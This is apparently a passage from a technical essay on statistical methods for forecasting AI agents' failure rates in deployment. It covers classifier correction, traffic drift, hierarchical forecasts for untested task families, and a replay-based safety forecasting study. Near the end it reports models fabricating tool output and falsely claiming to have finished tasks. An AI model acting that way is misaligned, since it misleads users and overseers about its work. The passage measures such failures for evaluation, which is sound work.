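Even an accurate classifier can greatly overstate the share of a rare family. Suppose 0.5% of tasks involve strong goal conflict, and the classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and 1% of all other tasks. Among 100,000 tasks, it flags 450 of the 500 with strong goal conflict and 995 of the other 99,500. It therefore flags 1.445% of tasks, almost three times the true share, and more than two thirds of the flagged tasks don't involve strong goal conflict.

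At a 12% failure rate, goal conflict would then appear to contribute 0.173 percentage points to the deployment failure rate instead of 0.06. If the wrongly flagged tasks were all routine code edits, the total for the tested families would rise from 0.375 to 0.488 points.

Write w for the true share, r for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Then

observed share = r·w + f·(1 − w)

and solving for w gives

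w = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

Here that is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). With several families, the developer needs a table of how often the classifier gives each label to tasks from each family, and uses it to solve for all the shares together.

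The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and f, and for a rare family f matters far more. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a category with a true share of 0.1% looks 90% more common than it is when the sensitivity r is 90% and the false-positive rate f is 0.1%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

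Measuring the classifier's false positive rate, f, precisely enough can require many human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 tasks as outside the goal-conflict family, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 of them. The estimated f of 1% has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which gives the corrected share of goal-conflict tasks a standard error of about 0.35 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a share of 0.5% from zero, no matter how many tasks the classifier has sorted.

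Checking the flagged tasks is much more efficient. About 31% of them (450 of 1,445) actually involve goal conflict, and a random sample of 300 would estimate this proportion with a standard error of 2.7 points. Multiplying the observed share by 31% and dividing by the sensitivity again gives 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.04 points from the check. An error in the sensitivity has a limited effect, since the share would be 0.56% if the sensitivity were really 80%. But the 31% depends on how common the family is, so the developer has to repeat the check when traffic changes.

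Someone also has to read those 300 tasks, which the privacy rules may not allow. Anthropic says it cannot manually inspect the data behind its API study and validates its classifications on internal data where possible. For Claude Code, Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. Johnston and colleagues tested their classifier of user types on a small sample of employees, and it labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers. Such checks are adequate for common categories but provide little information about false positives in a family with a 0.5% share.

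The formula is undefined if the classifier flags members and non-members of the family equally often, because the denominator r − f is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as r − f approaches zero. In an extreme case reported by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic check that decided whether their food-ordering agent had passed flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover a rate from that result. Reusing old values of r and f also assumes that the classifier errs at the same rates on new traffic.

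### Carrying uncertainty in the shares into the failure rate

The shares must add up to 100%, so their errors are related. A Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sets of shares, takes this into account. If the developer's sample contains cⱼ tasks from family j, and the developer starts with a uniform prior, the posterior for the five shares is

(w₁, …, w₅) ~ Dirichlet(1 + c₁, …, 1 + c₅)

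Suppose a sample of 2,000 tasks has the same shares as the worked example: 160 file clean-up tasks, 30 with credentials within reach, 10 with strong goal conflict, 1,600 routine code edits and 200 payments. The posterior mean for the share of tasks with strong goal conflict is 0.55%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.9%. The developer can then repeat the earlier simulation of the deployment failure rate, each time drawing a new set of shares from the posterior along with the failure rates.

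The share of goal conflict is very uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. With uniform priors on the failure rates, the total for the tested families has a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points, whether or not uncertainty in the shares is included. That uncertainty alone contributes 0.03 points. Almost all of the uncertainty in the total comes from the failure rate of routine code edits, and classifying more traffic would not make that rate more certain.

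The developer can account for classification errors by also drawing r and f in each repetition and correcting the shares before using them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar comments. The classifier had recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and each of 10,000 repetitions drew new values for both proportions. Each repetition also resampled whole papers, because pairs from one paper are related. When the observed share was below the false-positive rate, which would make the corrected share negative, the analysis set the corrected share to zero.

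A developer should likewise resample whole customers, because the Dirichlet calculation treats tasks as independent and gives intervals that are too narrow if a few customers send most of the tasks.

### Drift, exclusions and changing users

Within a few months, the deployment mix can change by far more than the sampling error. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. If each month supplied about 57,000 of the 400,000 sessions, the standard error of a monthly share would be roughly 0.2 percentage points, about one-seventieth of the 14-point fall.

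In the worked example, even the five-point shift from routine code edits to file clean-up adds 0.15 percentage points to the total, five times the 0.03 points from sampling 2,000 tasks. OpenAI has measured how much such shifts add to the error in its own failure forecasts.

Some changes in the deployment mix follow the calendar. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and office-agent conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, just before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions used samples from a single week, but Anthropic now samples continuously.

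Leaving out part of the traffic causes an error that a larger sample cannot reduce. Anthropic's Claude Code study omits scripted runs, which are often parts of unattended automated systems, and describes them as a substantial share of activity. The mix also differs by product. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions in a November 2026 study of research use, but 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks continuing to move from its chat product to its API, so chat logs alone would understate the amount of coding.

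New tools bring new kinds of users and tasks. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than six times as many weekly users in June as at the desktop app's launch in February. Knowledge workers, such as people who mainly produce reports and spreadsheets, made up about 20% of users and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. By June, a mix measured in January would have given knowledge workers' tasks too little weight.

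People also give an agent more work as it improves. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours in December 2025, and 25.6% did in May 2026. Suppose a new version of an agent cuts the failure rate on payments from 5% to 2.5%, and users respond by increasing payments from 10% to 20% of traffic. Payments would still contribute 0.5 percentage points to the deployment failure rate, whereas a forecast based on the old mix would have predicted 0.25.

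Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These habits can change the failure rate within a family even if the family's share of traffic stays the same, because a person who approves each step may stop a harmful action before the agent takes it.

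### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators mostly see aggregates that the developers choose to publish. Anthropic runs a public dashboard of Claude use by US state and occupation, and OpenAI publishes aggregated figures under the name OpenAI Signals. Neither source includes the logs, so outsiders cannot look for a rare family, check the classifier on real traffic, or find out how omitted customers differ. The Next Web notes that every statistic in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote the product.

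Evaluators can examine the methods more easily than the data. Johnston and colleagues print the category definitions from their classifier's instructions, and Anthropic publishes the full text of its Claude Code classifiers. An evaluator could use these to label sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and have people check the labels. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, can serve as a rough substitute for ordinary chat traffic. In both cases, the category shares would describe the people in the collection, who may differ greatly from a developer's paying customers.

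A company that uses the agent may know its own mix better than the model's developer does, because it can see whole tasks and any human review that follows. If evaluators publish a failure rate for each family along with the pooled rate, the company can weight the family rates by its own traffic shares.

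## Predicting failure rates for scenario types never tested

A company that weights published failure rates by its own traffic will often have tasks that belong to none of the tested families. In the worked example, payments make up 10% of traffic but have no trials. A hierarchical model can still forecast their failure rate because it estimates how much failure rates vary between families, as well as the rate for each tested family. The forecast assumes that payments are exchangeable with the tested families, and it is extremely wide because there are only four of them.

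### Drawing a new family from the population

The model treats the families' log-odds of failure as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread τ. If payments are exchangeable with the tested families, their log-odds θ_new are one more draw. The analyst doesn't know μ and τ, so the forecast averages over their posterior distribution given the test results y:

p(θ_new | y) = ∬ Normal(θ_new | μ, τ²) · p(μ, τ | y) dμ dτ

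Statisticians call this a posterior predictive distribution, and software usually approximates it by simulation. The program takes one pair of values for μ and τ from the posterior, draws θ_new from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and converts the result to a rate:

p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_new))

Several thousand repetitions give a distribution of plausible failure rates for payments. The distribution is wide partly because the analyst has only estimates of μ and τ. Even with the exact values, the analyst would not know where payments fall in the population, and could not find out by testing other families.

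### A rough calculation for payments

We can approximate the forecast by hand if we treat each family's observed log-odds as exact. Routine code edits had no failures, so their log-odds would be minus infinity. A common correction is to add half a failure and half a pass, which gives a rate of (0 + 0.5)/201, or 0.25%.

| Scenario family | Failure rate used | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 3% | −3.5 |
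| B: credentials within reach | 5% | −2.9 |
| C: strong goal conflict | 12% | −2.0 |
| D: routine code edits | 0.25% | −6.0 |

The four log-odds have a mean of −3.6 and a standard deviation s of 1.7. For k families, an interval for one further draw is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new family's own departure from the mean, and 1/k accounts for the uncertainty about the mean. Because s is also an estimate, the multiplier t comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Here s · √(1 + 1/4) is 1.9, and t is 1.64 for an 80% interval and 3.18 for a 95% interval.

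When converted back to failure rates, the forecast for payments has a median of about 2.7% and an 80% interval from about 0.1% to 38%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 92%, so it excludes almost no possible failure rates.

Adding half a failure to routine code edits makes the forecast for payments depend on how many routine trials were run. If the developer ran 2,000 routine trials instead of 200, again without a failure, the same adjustment would put that family's log-odds at −8.3, raise the spread to 2.8, and widen the 80% interval for payments to between 0.01% and 73%. Better evidence that routine edits are safe would make the payments forecast less certain, because it would show that families can differ even more. A full model with a binomial likelihood doesn't need the half failure, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Zero failures in 200 trials are compatible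 with any rate from zero to about 1.5%, and that range has no lower limit on the log-odds scale.

### The typical rate and the expected rate

The median failure rate for a new family is 2.7%, so the rate for payments is equally likely to be above or below that. The mean of the same distribution is about 12%, more than four times as high.

The mean failure rate is higher than the median because of the conversion from log-odds to rates. Increasing the log-odds by one unit from −3.6 raises the failure rate from 2.7% to 6.9%, or 4.2 percentage points. Decreasing them by one unit lowers it to 1.0%, or 1.7 points. Deviations in both directions are equally likely on the log-odds scale, but the upward ones change the rate more, which raises the mean. The gap between the median and the mean grows as the distribution widens.

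A developer who wants to know how many failures to expect needs the mean predicted failure rate. At 10% of traffic, payments would add 0.27 percentage points to the deployment failure rate if they were a typical family, but their expected contribution is 1.2 points, about three times the 0.375 points from all the tested families together. Multiplying the median by the traffic share would leave out the most important possibility, that payments scenarios fail a third of the time.

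The mean matters even more when the untested traffic consists of many small families. If ten new families each had 1% of traffic, some would probably have very low failure rates and a few would have high ones, and their combined failure rate would tend to be closer to the mean than to the median. That combined rate would still be uncertain, because an error in the estimated μ or τ affects all ten forecasts.

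### More trials or more families

The number of trials per family affects the interval only through s, which includes some sampling noise from the tests. A rough correction that removes all of this noise lowers s from 1.7 to about 1.5. The 95% interval for payments would then run from 0.01% to 86%, so even an unlimited number of trials on the same four families would hardly narrow the interval.

Adding families helps much more. The following intervals assume that the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds stay at −3.6 and 1.7.

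| Families tested | 80% interval for a new family | 95% interval for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% to 38% | 0.006% to 92% |
| 10 | 0.2% to 24% | 0.05% to 61% |
| 20 | 0.3% to 22% | 0.07% to 51% |
| Unlimited | 0.3% to 19% | 0.1% to 43% |

The interval narrows mostly over the first ten families, because the t multiplier falls quickly. After that, its width comes almost entirely from real differences between families, which further testing can measure but not reduce.

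One can also make a forecast without assuming a normal distribution. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) constructs intervals for new groups from exchangeability alone. If payments are exchangeable with the four tested families, they are equally likely to take any of the five places when all five are ranked by true failure rate. Payments then have a 20% chance of being the worst of the five and a 60% chance of falling between the best and worst tested families. The rough calculation gives a similar answer, a 23% chance that payments fail more often than the 12% observed for goal conflict.

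This argument cannot produce a 95% interval from four families. Dunn and colleagues show that an interval with error probability α can exclude any values only if there are at least 2/α − 1 groups, which is 39 families for a 95% interval. With fewer families, a 95% interval can exclude values only by assuming a shape for the population.

### The prior on the spread

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior distribution for the spread, and with four families the choice of prior can determine the result. The table shows results for four priors, using the same log-odds, again treated as exact, and a flat prior on the mean. The median forecast is 2.7% under all four.

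| Prior on the between-family spread | 80% interval for payments | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 1.3% to 5.5% | 3% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.3% to 19% | 7% |
| Half-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 0.1% to 37% | 11% |
| Uniform | 0.03% to 69% | 16% |

The half-normal prior with scale 0.1 comes from the HiBayES example on coding and reasoning questions. Here it gives a forecast that looks precise but conflicts with the data behind it. Even its 95% interval, about 0.8% to 8%, excludes the rates used for goal conflict and routine code edits, which are half of the families the developer tested. The uniform prior makes the forecast too wide, because it treats a spread of 20 as being as plausible as a spread of 2.

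*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general, and the half-t family when there are few groups. It also shows serious problems with inverse-gamma priors, then a common "noninformative" choice. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, while inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage. A half-t prior is a reasonable default for agent tests, but its scale still matters with four families, so the developer should publish the scale with the forecast.

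### Prediction intervals in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine studies of a treatment to predict how well it would work in a new setting. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each study has its own true effect, drawn from a common distribution, just as each scenario family has its own log-odds.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, objected that researchers usually reported only the average effect and its confidence interval. They compared eight real trials of albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely. The two sets had the same average effect and confidence interval because the larger number of invented studies offset their greater variation. A doctor would still have good reason to treat the two sets differently.

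Higgins and colleagues proposed reporting a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study:

μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

Here μ̂ is the estimated average, SE(μ̂) is its standard error, τ̂ is the estimated spread, and t has k − 2 degrees of freedom. In their example, 14 studies compared people with eating disorders and healthy controls on the ability to switch between tasks. The average difference was above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the true difference in a new study might be zero. A Bayesian version with a uniform prior on the spread gave an interval from −0.12 to 0.84.

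For payments, the formula gives an 80% interval from 0.1% to 42% and a 95% interval from about 0.002% to 98%, after a rough correction for sampling noise. The 95% confidence interval for the centre of the population is narrower, from 0.2% to 29%. Developers are most likely to report the interval around the pooled rate, 5% plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points, which provides almost no information about a family outside the test.

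Using k − 2 degrees of freedom is a compromise. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty in the spread and points out that the interval relies on normality throughout.

A more serious problem is that a single prediction interval from a few studies can be badly wrong even if the method works on average. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies under 3,024 combinations of conditions. One method, which resamples from the fitted model, kept its average coverage close to 95% even with three to five studies. But with five studies that differed substantially, about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the population of true effects, and a few covered only 20 to 60%. Individual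 intervals consistently had close to 95% coverage only with a very large number of studies, such as 100. The interval for payments may likewise be far too wide or far too narrow, and we can't tell which from the four families.

Such intervals are worth reporting even when they are very wide. If the forecast failure rate for payments runs from near zero to 92%, a reader who sees only the pooled 5% will be much too confident about payments. Some researchers still prefer to leave these intervals out. *Response to commentary on "pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia"*, a reply to critics of a review of a cancer drug, declines to report one because it could run from nearly 0% to nearly 100% of patients responding. The reply calls that unhelpful and potentially confusing, and prefers the confidence interval around the average. That description is fair, but omitting the interval does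 not make the next group of patients any more predictable.

A wide forecast can be presented more readably. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies in which the treatment does a relevant amount of good or harm. A developer could similarly choose an unacceptable failure rate and report the chance of exceeding it. Under the rough calculation, payments have about a 68% chance of failing more than 1% of the time.

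Another option is to set a maximum interval width beforehand. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how often patients have particular conditions, calculated approximate intervals for proportions on the log-odds scale and did not pool results when the interval was wider than 10%. The interval in the worked example is far wider than that. The review's shortcut, the average plus or minus twice the spread, is unsuitable with only four families because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated average and spread. For payments, it would give an upper limit of 45% instead of 92%.

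### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

The four families are invented, so they cannot show how much real groups of agent tasks differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It analyses nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-based project, and 13 from the Harbor Index, a curated collection of difficult tasks. Each benchmark corresponds roughly to a scenario family, and the outcome measured is task success instead of harmful action.

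The main data set contains 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to the log-odds of success, with separate spreads for benchmarks, tasks, models, scaffolds and their combinations. Under the half-t prior with scale 2.5, the spread between benchmarks was 2.45, with a 95% interval from 1.39 to 4.21. The spread between tasks within a benchmark was almost the same, 2.41, but its interval was much narrower, from 2.25 to 2.58, because the data include far more tasks than benchmarks.

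These estimates imply a very wide forecast for a new benchmark. For a typical model, scaffold and task, the average log-odds of success are −1.95, or a success rate of about 12%. With a spread of 2.45, the 80% interval for another benchmark runs from 0.6% to 77%, and it would be wider if it included error in the two estimates. The invented spread of 1.7 is therefore not too large compared with real agent data, although nobody knows whether harmful actions vary between families as much as skill does.

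Higgins and colleagues advise that an analyst with two to four studies can base the prior for the spread on similar meta-analyses. A developer following this advice might borrow the 2.45. The 80% interval for payments would then be 0.1% to 48%.

Hardy and colleagues were mainly interested in rankings. They defined reliability as the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds in the test. Within each of the nine benchmarks, they calculated how much reliability would improve with an unlimited number of similar tasks, and the largest gain was 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

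The reason is that some models do better with certain scaffolds or on certain benchmarks, and repeating the same kind of task never averages this out. With unlimited tasks and one scaffold, reliability across n benchmarks is

m / (m + a + (b + c)/n)

where m is the variance of the lasting differences between models, a the variance from how well models suit scaffolds, b the variance from how well they suit benchmarks, and c the variance from all three in combination. The estimated spreads give m = 0.61, a = 0.13, b = 0.27 and c = 0.30. Reliability is then 0.46 with one benchmark and 0.76 with nine. Hardy and colleagues' own projections, for a fixed and finite number of tasks, are similar. Spreading the same tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

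They also checked the pooled model on four benchmarks it had not used. Its ranking of models agreed with the new rankings better than a plain average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. The pooled model did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Predicting a failure rate is harder than predicting a ranking. If a new benchmark is harder by the same amount for every model, every score falls but the ranking stays the same. The variance between benchmarks is about 6.0 on the log-odds scale, ten times the variance between models, and all of it adds to the uncertainty of a predicted score. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were consistently less reliable than rankings, with reliability close to zero on several benchmarks. A developer may therefore have good evidence that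 a new agent is safer than the old one on untested tasks, but very little evidence about how often either one fails.

Hardy and colleagues also restrict their claims to benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds like those in their data. They say that generalizing to new benchmark-like tasks does not show that a benchmark represents real-world uses, and that partial pooling does not correct for selective evaluation or reporting. This matters for safety tests because developers often choose scenarios that produce failures.

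### Using what is known about the new family

Besides knowing that payments are a fifth family, the developer knows that they involve particular tools, that the agent may be unable to reverse them, and that mistakes cost money. If such features explain part of the variation between the tested families, including them in the model narrows the forecast, because τ then covers only the variation they leave unexplained.

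For example, the temptation feature used earlier groups ordinary payment tasks with two tested families, file clean-up and routine code edits, because none of them contains a planted temptation. Centring the forecast on those two families lowers the median from 2.7% to 0.9%, and the 80% interval becomes 0.04% to 16%. The upper end of the 95% interval is still 91%, because each centre is estimated from only two families and the remaining spread from the differences within two pairs of families.

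With one numerical feature x, the width of the interval is proportional to

τ̂ · √(1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the feature's average in the tested families. The last term grows as the new family moves away from that average. Suppose a developer has tested 20 families with the same mean and spread as before and scores each by how much the agent's tools allow it to change. Higher scores go with more failures and explain half of the variance. For a new family with an average score, the 80% interval is 0.5% to 13%, compared with 0.3% to 22% without the feature. For one whose score is three standard deviations above average, it is 12% to 88%.

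That second interval is also less trustworthy than its width suggests. It allows for error in the slope but assumes the straight line continues into a region where the developer tested nothing. Agents might become more cautious when their tools are powerful, and the line would then slope in the wrong direction.

If a feature has the same value in every tested family, the data contain no information about its effect. None of the four families in the worked example involves moving money, so any coefficient for that feature would come entirely from the prior. File clean-up provides some evidence about irreversible actions, since deleted files may be unrecoverable, but one such family is too few to isolate the effect.

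In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) measured how much task features help predict whether coding agents succeed. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They predicted each task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. Accuracy was the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

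For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the features raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.84. When the researchers held out a whole benchmark, the features raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.64 to 0.74 on GSO, a test of making programs faster. A model also fitted to the held-out results reached 0.91 on both. The features therefore help predict results on a new kind of task, but much less than actual results would, and Ge and colleagues call these forecasts a coarse first estimate.

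The richest set of features combined a language model's ratings with a numerical encoding of the task's text. It gave the best or nearly the best forecasts for new tasks within a benchmark, but the ratings alone did better on both held-out benchmarks. A few features with a plausible connection to failure may therefore be safer for extrapolation than many features that happen to fit the tested families. Even high accuracy on this measure would not establish a failure rate, because the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, and multiplying all the odds by ten leaves that order unchanged.

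Some features describe the test rather than the task. Higgins and colleagues separate real diversity between studies from bias in how researchers conducted them, and argue that a forecast should include only the diversity. They suggest adding the sources of bias to the regression and then predicting for a study without them. For agents, one such source is how hard the writers tried to provoke a failure. Unless the model includes it, the 2.7% is a forecast for payments tested by the same writers with the same pressure, not for payments as users request them. The correction works only if the suite also includes ordinary families.

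### Tasks unlike anything tested

A critic can object that payments were never drawn from the tested population. The writers chose clean-up, credentials, goal conflict and code edits for their own reasons, and payments came from users, so no sampling procedure justifies treating payments as a fifth draw. A new kind of task may also allow new kinds of failure, such as paying the same invoice twice, which have no counterpart in the tested families.

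Higgins and colleagues answer a version of this objection for medicine, where studies aren't sampled at random because researchers design each one in response to earlier results. They argue that a Bayesian analysis requires only the judgement that the effects are similar and that nobody can say beforehand which will be larger. Their prediction interval therefore applies to a new study "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones.

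The interval therefore depends on the assumption that the developer could not have said in advance whether the agent would fail more or less often on payments than on the tested families. Under that assumption, and given the model and the prior, there is an 80% probability that the failure rate lies between 0.1% and 38%. Someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the interval. For example, an analyst who knows that every payment requires a person's approval should expect a lower rate, while one who knows that the agent received no training on payment systems may expect a higher one. Without any assumption of this kind, an analyst can say only that the failure rate lies between 0% and 100%.

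The conditional forecast can still guide a decision, because it shows that even if payments resemble the tested families, the results so far cannot rule out a failure rate of one in three. The critic's doubts about the resemblance usually justify more uncertainty, so both sides can agree that the existing tests are not enough to release the payments feature.

They can also agree that the next step is to test payments directly. If the developer ran 59 independent trials on payments and none failed, the 95% upper limit on that family's failure rate would be 5%. Those trials would reduce the uncertainty about payments far more than testing any number of other families. The limit would apply only to payment scenarios like those tested, so the developer should base the trials on the payments that users actually request.

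## Forecasts of failure rates checked against production traffic

After release, a developer can check a forecast by counting the same failures in production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for a series of chat models. They made their main forecasts by replaying real conversations. They also tried to convert results on adversarial prompts into production rates. A developer would have to do the same conversion whenever the test scenarios are harder than real tasks.

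### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations with a model already in use. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for each kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the same grader, with the same instructions, checks the new model's replies in production.

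As with tests that follow an operational profile, the results need no reweighting. The developer does not have to define scenario families, estimate their shares or decide how to handle requests that fit none of them. The forecast still assumes that users will send the new model similar requests. It also covers only one reply at a time, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

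Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The data exclude business customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attachments. The main results therefore concern chat, though some replies used tools such as a browser.

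The grader checked replies for 20 categories of failure. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All were rare. Fabricated facts, the most common failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic, occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies. If the grader makes the same mistakes on simulated and real replies, the two failure rates can agree even though both are wrong.

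The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### From adversarial prompts to production rates

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in real use. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but the same failure occurred in 13.2 of every 100,000 real replies.

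To convert one rate into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of nine content categories:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and q is its failure rate in production. The parameters α and β were estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4's test result was then put into the equation to forecast its production failure rate. Each line has two parameters and was fitted to only three data points.

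Refitting the lines to the published rates gives slopes (α) between about −1.0 and 0.8 in the eight categories where the test produced failures. The slopes for sexual content and violent wrongdoing are negative, so a worse test result leads to a lower forecast. If selection on failure multiplied every model's odds of failure by the same factor, α would be close to 1, because odds and rates are nearly equal when failures are rare. A developer could then measure the factor once and divide by it.

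Three models are too few to estimate any slope well, and the factor between test and production odds also changed a great deal. For hate, GPT-5's odds of failure were about 1,200 times as high on the test as in production. The factor was about 500 for GPT-5.1 and about 120 for GPT-5.2. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test failure rate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the production rate only halved. OpenAI may have improved the model more on prompts like those in the test than on other requests.

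The conversion is also unreliable when a test produces no failures. GPT-5.4 had none on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4. None of the models failed on the test for extremism, where the forecast was 0.1 and the observed rate was 4.6. Both forecasts are above zero only because the researchers added half a failure to each count.

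### Did failures become more or less common?

An easier task is to predict whether a failure will become more or less common with the next model. Nine categories and three releases give 27 such predictions.

| Predictions of direction | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
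| Factor of at least 1.5, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Williams and colleagues report the first two rows, and the last two follow from their category results. Extremism affects the comparison because Challenging Prompts gave 0% for every model, which counts as a wrong prediction each time. The simulation predicted all three changes in extremism correctly, and without them its lead across all changes is only one prediction. A test that never produces a failure has a real weakness, but a developer could perhaps fix it by adding harder prompts.

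### The size of the errors

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median forecast of actual rates was off by a factor of 1.5, while the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

But some categories are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easy to get. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's production rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

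The team had registered two hypotheses about accuracy: that simulation would beat the previous model's rates, and that it would beat the converted Challenging Prompts results. It scored each forecast p against K failures in N real replies by the negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. For each hypothesis, the team averaged the differences in score over categories. It then compared this average with those obtained by reversing the sign of the difference in every possible combination of categories. A small p-value means that few combinations favour the simulation as strongly as the real data do.

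| Forecasts | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, blind to the outcome | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team corrected two errors after seeing the production results, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rates look like a worse forecast.

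The corrected analysis does not support the first hypothesis. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues do not count this result as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcome.

A few common failures largely determine the average. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 198, a success that no forecast based on past rates could have matched. However, it forecast 127 for fabricated facts, well below both the previous rate of 268 and the observed 322, and this error almost exactly cancels the success in the scoring.

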